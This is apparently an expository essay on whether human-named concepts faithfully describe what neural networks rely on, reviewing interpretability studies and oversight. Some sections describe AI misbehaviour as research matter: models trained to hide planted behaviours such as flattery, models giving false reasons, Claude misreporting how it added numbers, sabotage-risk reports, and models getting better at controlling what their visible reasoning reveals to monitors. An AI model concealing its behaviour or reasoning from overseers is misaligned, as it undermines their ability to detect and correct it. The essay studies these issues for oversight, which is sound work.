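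Researchers also disagree over whether better language models still become more similar to vision networks. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* and found that the result depended on caption quality. The correlation between a language model's agreement with a vision network and its score on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation between agreement and performance on mathematics problems, although Huh and colleagues had reported one. With good captions, vision and language networks shared just over three in ten neighbours, compared with about five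 in ten for two networks of the same kind. These tests used 1,024 pairs at a time, so they concern the broad structure that Koepke and colleagues accept.

### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

Agreement between vision and language models is some evidence that vision networks share human categories, because people wrote the text the language models learned from. If a vision network groups pictures roughly as their captions do, broad names such as "car" or "mushroom" probably fit its groups. CLIP's performance also fell in a human-like way when researchers removed shape or texture from images, which supports the same conclusion, although CLIP learned from captions directly.

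The same evidence can't show whether "red cap" fits. Suppose a sample of 1,024 pictures contains 11 mushrooms. Whether a network groups them by speckle or by colour, each mushroom's ten nearest neighbours will be the other ten mushrooms, so two networks that differ in this way will still score a perfect 1 on them. Only a sample with many mushrooms could distinguish the two networks. Even then, shared neighbours would show what the activations have in common, which may differ from what the networks rely on.

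In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people, using data from classic psychology experiments. Participants in those experiments had sorted everyday items into categories, such as birds and furniture, and rated how typical each item was. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The models' activations formed broad groups similar to the human ones but reflected typicality poorly. Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories by how much it compressed the items and how much detail it lost. The models' categories were more efficient by this measure, while the human categories kept distinctions that take more information to store.

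One possible explanation is that people need concepts for purposes that the score leaves out, such as acting and making inferences in unfamiliar situations. The result suggests that a broad label can be right even when the examples a reader associates with it are wrong. Koepke and colleagues, using a different method, also found that agreement is strongest for broad categories.

Convergence may also partly reflect what researchers choose to build. Huh and colleagues note that developers often aim for human-like performance, which could push networks towards human-like categories even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit the hypothesis to systems that do many tasks, since a specialised system may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of the world.

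### How language models add two numbers

Arithmetic is a good test because people and networks agree on the answers and most people learn the same written method. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, for an answer of 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something quite different in three mid-sized language models. The activation for a number a contains a part that grows steadily with a, and several pairs of values of the form

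cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair gives a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 36, 46 and 56 are all in the same place. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles.

| T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
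| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle for T = 10, they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much harder to get wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced parts of the models' activations with values calculated from these circles and found that the models relied on the circles for addition. They did not establish exactly how the models combine the angles.

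*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, and a parallel path computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 has the right last digit. The two studies may describe related things, since a feature for the last digit repeats every ten numbers, like the circle for T = 10.

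When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which wasn't the method it had used. Its actual method, combining a rough estimate with the last digit, can be described in ordinary English, so a lack of words didn't cause the substitution. The model had presumably learned how people explain addition from human text, separately from learning how to add.

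So a network can give the same answers as people without using the same method. The circles the network uses to add have no everyday name, but anyone who can read a clock can learn the idea. These results apply to small sums that older models answered directly. A model that writes out the column addition first may well use what it has written.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether people can understand what networks do, not whether they already have the concepts. They call a concept alien if it matters to a network's computation but people could never understand it. Under the strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external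 memory. Under the weak version, they can understand most of what is important.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture that interpretability research depends on, without arguing that either version is true. They say that a convincing case against the weak version should lead researchers to consider changing direction. The principle is hard to test because nobody has yet defined which systems it covers. Testing it also requires a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variation explained, but the toy network from Lampinen and colleagues showed that this can be a poor guide to importance.

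| Hypothesis | What would refute it | What follows for human names if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Equally capable systems whose summaries can't be translated into each other, or widely shared summaries that people lack | Everyday names fit most of the summaries that networks learn |
| Platonic representation | Broadly trained networks that stop growing more alike as they improve, even with well-matched data | Nothing directly, because it compares networks with each other |
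| Explanatory optimism | Important features that people cannot understand even with time and help | People can learn the features, which may not have names yet |

Explanatory optimism is compatible with the premise that networks often rely on unnamed features, because those features may be named later. Freiesleben points out that human concepts keep changing. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts about hunting that we no longer understand.

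### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between the activations of the program's neural network and human chess concepts. This is good evidence for convergence, because AlphaZero could not have copied the concepts from people.

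In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used a four-step method to look for concepts that people did not have.

1. They collected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve concepts it had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines. They looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the better and worse lines.
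3. They found other positions that fitted the same vector, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether it improved on the rest.
4. They kept only vectors that they could rebuild more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of those left. These figures don't show that people couldn't learn the removed candidates, because many were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

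Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles, with each grandmaster given puzzles based on three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
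|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, their counts give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported, though probably not due to chance.

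The study had no control group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that studying the solutions may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves in general. A player can also find AlphaZero's move for a different reason, so correct answers don't prove that the player learned the same concept.

One of the puzzles shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, to gain a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The plan combined familiar parts in a new way. Schut and colleagues loosely describe another concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board,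 but warn that such labels oversimplify. In the terms of the mushroom table, the label is too broad, but the player can learn the concept from examples without it.

### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues propose creating new words for machine concepts instead of using the nearest existing ones. If a neuron responds to something like sentiment, they would label that concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment. A useful new word must be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. People could combine it with other words, which is difficult with a paragraph-long description.

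They reject the view that larger models will come to share human categories, arguing that adversarial examples will probably persist and that superhuman systems will do things people don't yet know how to do. Neither reason is conclusive, because interference between nameable features might explain some adversarial examples, and the chess study suggests that people can learn at least part of what a superhuman system knows.

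Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, until requests containing the word produced the kind of answer they had chosen. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, describes a word trained on very short, single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, the small model Gemma-3-4B suggested "lack". This looked like a mistake, but when the researchers requested a tiramisu recipe and asked for "a lack answer", the model replied in a few clipped words. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terseness. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

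This is only one example, but it shows that a correct explanation in words can be easy for people to misunderstand. "Lack" was a good description for the model but a poor one for people. Putting the word back into a prompt exposed the difference because it tested how the word affected the model rather than how sensible it sounded.

The experiments started from concepts that researchers had put into the training data, such as short answers, which people can already name. They show that a model can attach a new word to a pattern and often describe it, but not that the method can find an unnamed feature the model already relies on, or that people can learn such a feature from the model's description.

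### Shared, learnable and unlearnable features

A single network can have features that people share, features that people could learn, and perhaps features that people could never learn. The mix seems to depend on the task.

| Task | Shared with people | Not shared, but learnable | No human description yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday things | Broad categories | Probably some fine visual detail | Some non-robust features |
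| Adding small numbers | Rough size and last digit | Positions on circles | How the models combine the angles |
| Chess | Many standard concepts | Some new plans, at least for grandmasters | Unknown |
| Narrow predictions from medical images | Some visible signs of disease | Scanner traces, in principle | Whatever in a knee X-ray predicted diet |

The last column doesn't list unlearnable features, because none of these studies shows that a feature is unlearnable. A failed explanation wouldn't be enough to show this, since a better teacher or picture might succeed. But the successes come from favourable cases. Small sums are simple enough to analyse completely, and Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that another program had already learned from examples. Nobody knows how often people would succeed with features chosen only for their effect on a network's output.

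Convergence on human categories is a good reason to trust broad names for what general-purpose networks rely on. It is a much weaker reason to trust detailed names or descriptions of the method a network uses, and it gives little support to names for what specialised networks rely on.

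## Tests that can expose a wrong description

Convergence between networks makes broad names more believable, but researchers still need tests to determine whether "red cap" is right for a particular network. They can plant a feature in a model and see whether a tool reports it, measure how much of the model's behaviour the named concepts account for, look for contradictions among those concepts, or compare the explanation with alternatives.

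### Planting a shortcut

For most networks, nobody knows the correct explanation, so we can't tell when a tool's answer is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by putting shortcuts into the training data themselves. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, such as hands from before puberty.

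Training on marked pictures doesn't guarantee that a network relies on the mark, so the team checked by intervention. They took unmarked pictures that the network had not assigned to the marked class, added the signal, and calculated

spurious score = (pictures that switch to the marked class) / (all pictures tested)

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The correct explanation was then known. When a spurious network is given an X-ray with a tag, the heatmap should highlight only the tag.

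Three measures then compared explanations:

- The known-signal measure uses pictures with the signal, and compares the spurious network's explanation with the correct one. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure uses pictures without the signal, and compares the spurious network's explanation with a normal network's. A high score is bad, because someone who sees only ordinary pictures gets no warning.
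- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on pictures with the signal. A high score is bad, because the explanation looks similar whether or not the network relies on the signal.

For heatmaps, the scores measure how alike two maps look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

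| | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also did so to some extent for networks that ignored it. None of them reliably revealed the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly, so the scores did not reveal that a network relied on a tag.

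The cause-for-concern scores fit the paper's title less well. On the team's scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, so two of these three methods produced noticeably different maps for spurious and normal networks, even on ordinary pictures. But this difference helps only someone who has both networks to compare, because someone with just one doesn't know what its map should look like.

The team also tested whether explanations helped people. They asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a model before. The team warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted signal.

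| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

No method led unwarned people to reject the faulty classifier, and only TCAV led warned people to reject it. Explanations lowered the unwarned group's rating from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these tools can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but can't be trusted to alert people who don't already suspect a problem.

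### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measures and the conclusion. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps, some ideal and some pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 for a known signal, and the noise 0.965. Both scored above 0.99 on the cause-for-concern measure, so the measures barely distinguished a perfect explanation tool from a useless one.

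Their own score replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier studied explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell which kind of network had produced an explanation it hadn't seen. The score is its accuracy on the remaining 60 networks, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes:

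| Artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps revealed the shortcut even on artefact-free pictures from unrelated classes, where people could see nothing unusual. On flat shapes, heatmaps did less well (0.72 to 0.83) and influential training pictures did best.

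Both studies can be right, because heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut that people cannot see. The classifier also had a large advantage, because it learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on the same artefact. It could detect that a network relied on the artefact but could not identify what the artefact was. Concept-based explanations usually retained the least information. Cardozo and colleagues attribute this partly to their size, since a few concept values can hold much less information than a whole heatmap.

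### Planted rules in language models

Tests on language models have used planted behaviours in much the same way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model writes many passages for the target to continue.

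Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit with any type of model. The SAE tool passed on only those points in the text where the active entries shared a theme and discarded the rest as probable noise, which would tend to hide a behaviour whose entries don't form a familiar theme. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence, so a poor result isn't always due to the tool.

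In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether tools can show what a model relies on. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields such as colour and horsepower. Each model's hidden rule used one to four of the fields. Some models also learned to give a false reason that mentioned only fields the rule ignored. An investigating system saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted further decisions.

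For models that gave no reasons, accuracy was 75.0% with no tool, 79.7% with RelP, a method based on gradients, 74.9% with sparse autoencoders, and 73.3% with circuit tracing, which maps how internal features affect each other. When a model gave false reasons, reading them lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%.

Zhong and colleagues then measured what each tool's field scores depended on. With RelP, 56% of the variation depended on whether a field was in the rule, and 3% on which field it was. With the logit lens, which reads an activation as if the model were about to produce a word from it, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens therefore mostly detected which fields the input contained, whether or not the model used them. SAE scores were no better than chance at separating fields in the rule from the others. Someone using the logit lens or an SAE could easily make a false attribution,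 concluding that a model relied on colour when it only represented colour.

One weakness of planted tests is that the model may not reliably show the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models and accepted only 7. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

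The training method also affects how easily tools can find a planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Four tools still revealed the quirks much more easily with some methods than with others. Mixing a quirk into a model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. Good results on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well a tool works on natural ones, and Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether such results carry over at all.

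Someone has to think of a feature before planting it, so nearly all planted features have ordinary names. The tools in the 2022 study did worst on blur, the planted feature closest to an unnamed visual pattern.

### Completeness

A planted feature tests a tool, whereas completeness tests a set of concepts for the model that someone wants to explain. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how accurate the model would be if it had only the concepts to work with:

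completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (the model's accuracy − chance)

Suppose the concepts alone give 78% accuracy, the full model gives 92% and guessing gives 50%. Completeness is then (0.78 − 0.50) / (0.92 − 0.50) = 0.67, so the concepts account for two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

1. For each input, the researchers measure how strongly the activation points along each concept vector, ignoring weak values.
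2. They train a small network to rebuild the activation from those measurements.
3. They run the rest of the original model on the rebuilt activation and count how many answers are correct.

A low completeness score is a useful warning because nobody has to guess the missing feature first, but it doesn't show how much is missing. Suppose a model calls a mushroom poisonous if it has either a red cap or white gills but not both, and each feature occurs independently in half of the mushrooms. Knowing only the cap colour doesn't help predict the model's answer, so "red cap" has a completeness of 0 although it is half of the rule. Yeh and colleagues show that leaving out just one concept can have the same effect, however many there are.

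A high completeness score is harder to interpret. In the mushroom classifier, the score for "poisonous" is 0.1s + 0.9u, where s is the cap colour, u is the speckle and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If the model answers "poisonous" whenever this score is above zero, and the variation in speckle that cap colour doesn't explain is bell-shaped, cap colour alone predicts the model's answer for 99% of photographs. If the model is always right, "red cap" has a completeness of (0.99 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.98, but the model relies nine times as much on the speckle as on the cap colour. Leakage can raise the completeness score further.

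Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure how well concepts recover the model's own outputs instead of the correct labels. This suits an explanation better, because a model's mistakes need explaining too. They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is the typical distance between the real activation and the one rebuilt from the concepts. Fidelity error is how far the output moves when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. It is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can magnify a change in the activation. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error is at most 0.6. Completeness error is the error of the best possible method for predicting the output from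 the concepts. It can't exceed the fidelity error, because rebuilding the activation and running the model on it is one such method.

Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts in ResNet-50 and found fidelity errors of only about a quarter or a tenth of the guaranteed maximum, depending on the layer. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affected the output.

None of these quantities depends on the concepts' names, so every number would stay the same if the labels were shuffled and the speckle were called "ring on the stem". The completeness error would also be the same if the concepts were s + u and s − u instead of s and u, because each pair can be calculated from the other. Kůr and colleagues say that what the concepts mean "requires separate evaluation". Explanations written as whole sentences also need separate evaluation, as the NLA that began with false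 statements showed.

### Contradictions among concepts

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for a missing concept by examining how it affects the relations between named ones. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean shortens both. Adding the concept of depth resolves the contradiction.

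To apply this to a network, they train a concept bottleneck model and an SAE on the same activations. The bottleneck model provides a direction q for each named concept, and the SAE provides a direction d for each dictionary entry. If two concepts both resemble the same entry, they should usually resemble each other. Two concepts and an entry are "frustrated" if

sign of sim(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign of [sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d)]

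For example, if two concepts have similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 with the entry but −0.4 with each other, the signs clash with a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A pair's score is the strength of its strongest clash with any entry.

An ordinary angle between directions would count properties that don't matter for the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore also train a simple classifier for the task and define similarity as

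sim(a, b) = aᵀFb / √(aᵀFa × bᵀFb)

where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. Here p is the probability it gives to a class, and g is the gradient of its score. Directions count for more if moving along them changes the score.

On 600 artificial datasets, this measure was higher when a hidden concept clashed with the named ones, while ordinary angles did not reliably show the difference. Such clashes also lowered the accuracy of the bottleneck models, but for an unrestricted model the task was no harder than when the hidden concept fitted the named ones.

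Two tests used real data. One used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, with positive and negative sentiment as the named concepts and emotional intensity as the hidden one. The other used photographs of gulls and terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the named concepts and a solid wing pattern as the hidden one. In both tests, the named concepts clashed more when the model lacked the hidden concept than when the model included it.

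This evidence is weak. The p-value in each case was 0.0488, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and came from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The researchers had also picked hidden concepts that all had ordinary names and that they knew would clash. With an unknown concept, the method would only point to an SAE entry, which someone would still have to interpret.

The method would not find the speckle in the mushroom classifier. The classifier's score is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every input. Every similarity is therefore exactly 1 or −1, and the signs can never clash. A more complicated model might not help, because the signs clash only if a hidden feature disrupts the expected relations. Features that closely follow a named concept are the easiest to mistake for it, but they are also less likely to disrupt those relations.

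### Random networks and rival explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and parts of its brain seemed to respond. Their analysis had tested so many points that some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, since many tools produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates and comparing them with explicit alternatives.

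The simplest alternative is that the network has learned nothing relevant. To test this, researchers run the same tool on B random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so even 20 can be enough to get below 0.05. Researchers have used similar reasoning to check SAEs against random dictionaries.

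The paper applies the test to probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so layers that don't beat the random copies may still contain the information. The list of numbers that represents each word already contains much of it, and some survives random processing.

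Beating random copies is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. "Red cap" would probably pass, because the trained mushroom classifier does treat most red caps differently from other caps. The harder problem is what statisticians call non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well and more data of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

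Asking different questions about a network can help expose a wrong description. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that predicts the answers to a chosen set of questions about the network, and defines its error as the average over those questions. The explanation "red cap" correctly predicts the mushroom classifier's answer for 99% of ordinary photographs. It also predicts that the answer will flip if someone changes a cap's colour and leaves the speckle alone. On the same assumptions as before, the answer flips only about 2.5% of the time.

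If the available questions can't distinguish between the explanations, the paper recommends reporting every one that still fits instead of picking one. For the mushroom classifier, an honest report based on ordinary photographs would be "cap colour or something that goes with it". This is less satisfying than "red cap", but it doesn't misdescribe the model. The approach can only compare explanations that someone has proposed, so it would miss "speckle" if nobody had suggested it.

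### Checking one explanation

These tests can be combined to check a single explanation, here "the model relies on red caps".

1. State the explanation as a prediction that could fail, such as "recolouring red caps brown changes the answer in at least 80% of photographs". Choose the threshold before looking at any results.
2. Plant a feature in a copy of the model, preferably one that is hard to name, such as blur. Confirm by intervention that the copy relies on it. If the tool misses it, the tool's failure to report other features means little.
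3. Run the tool on at least 20 random copies of the network. If the explanation does as well there, it says nothing about what the model has learned.
4. List rival explanations. Include properties that go with red caps, recorded facts such as the camera or the place, and measurable quantities without everyday names, such as sharpness and fine contrast.
5. Change the cap colour while holding each rival fixed, then do the reverse. If neither change affects the answer, make both together, as in the experiments that removed two visual cues at once, because either may be enough alone.
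6. Measure completeness against the model's own outputs, on edited photographs as well as ordinary ones.
7. Examine the photographs for which the explanation predicts the wrong answer, and any contradictions among the concepts. Whatever these cases have in common is a new rival for step 4.
8. Report the explanation together with the rivals it beat, the rivals that nobody tested and the share of the behaviour that remains unexplained.

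The main gap is in step 5, because nobody can deliberately change a feature they haven't thought of. A partial remedy would be to take the part of the activation that the named concepts leave out and swap it between two inputs. If the answer changes, the model relies on something unnamed, although the swap doesn't reveal what.

This test works only if the unnamed feature lies outside the named directions. In the mushroom classifier, the "red cap" direction calculated from the difference of averages contains most of the speckle. Typical variation along that direction moves the model's score by 0.93, compared with only 0.20 for the remainder. Swapping the remainder would therefore seldom change the answer, and the investigator would probably conclude that "red cap" was nearly the whole explanation.

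## Oversight that relies on such explanations

The fourth premise is that overseers act on explanations in human terms. People now use these explanations when they decide whether to release an AI model, refuse a loan or trust a diagnosis. Mistaking "red cap" for the whole explanation does harm only when somebody acts on it. How much harm a wrong name does depends on the decision and on what other evidence people have.

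### Where decisions rest on explanations

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Explanations of a model's internals already have a role in audits. In a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, Anthropic claimed that the model could not have undermined the company's own assessment of it. Exploratory interpretability work was part of the evidence, alongside tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage and its limited reliability on complex tasks. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, also noted the interpretability work in its review of the report.

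Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers later models. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Misalignment means goals or tendencies that the developer didn't intend. The conclusion rests on experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the new models' training, and an assessment of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

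Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they fail for different reasons. If four checks each missed 30% of dangerous models independently, together they would miss under 1%, but if they all missed the same models, together they would still miss 30%. A hazard that nobody would recognise even when they saw it could escape both the assessment of the new models and the record of the earlier ones.

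The EU's AI Act also creates a demand for explanations. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems, including ones for credit scoring, to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

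Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose a credit model relies on an unnamed pattern in the timing of small payments, and a tool reports "short credit history" because the two usually go together. The bank can give that reason for refusing a loan in good faith. The applicant reapplies two years later with a longer history and is refused again because the timing of the payments hasn't changed.

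Lenders may also prefer some explanations to others. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, though less so when the explanations were framed as purely financial. So a tool that reports "short credit history" for a pattern that tracks race would replace the information that made lenders hesitate with a reason they are comfortable with.

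The hip-fracture network had learned to use patient and hospital details, but if a tool had reported "fracture line", a doctor would have had little reason to doubt it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images with an AI's help. Adding explanations did more harm than good in some situations, possibly because people found them too persuasive.

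### How much weight internal explanations must carry

A mistaken explanation matters less in an audit if the conclusion would stand without it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, on behalf of METR, Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and used only the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

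If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, an error in an explanation of a model's internals probably wouldn't change that conclusion today. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so the case for safety will need better evidence about models' goals.

Much of that evidence currently comes from the reasoning that models write out as they work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

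Tools that read activations are an obvious candidate for overseeing models that don't write out their reasoning, but this is also where the tools' errors are hardest to detect. Overseers can compare a natural language autoencoder's description with the model's written reasoning if there is any. Otherwise, they can check the description only with whatever experiments they can run.

### False reassurance and false alarm

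A wrong description can make an overseer miss a real danger or suspect one that isn't there. If a model has a dangerous tendency that matches no familiar concept, a tool may report nothing worrying, or only something harmless that accompanies it. If a harmless calculation resembles a familiar danger, the tool may report "deception". The rigged sum that Opus 4.6 answered correctly could easily have caused a false alarm, because the natural language autoencoder's text mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer.

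The rational response to a report depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose releasing a dangerous model costs H, delaying a safe one costs D, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Delay is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means

p > D / (D + H)

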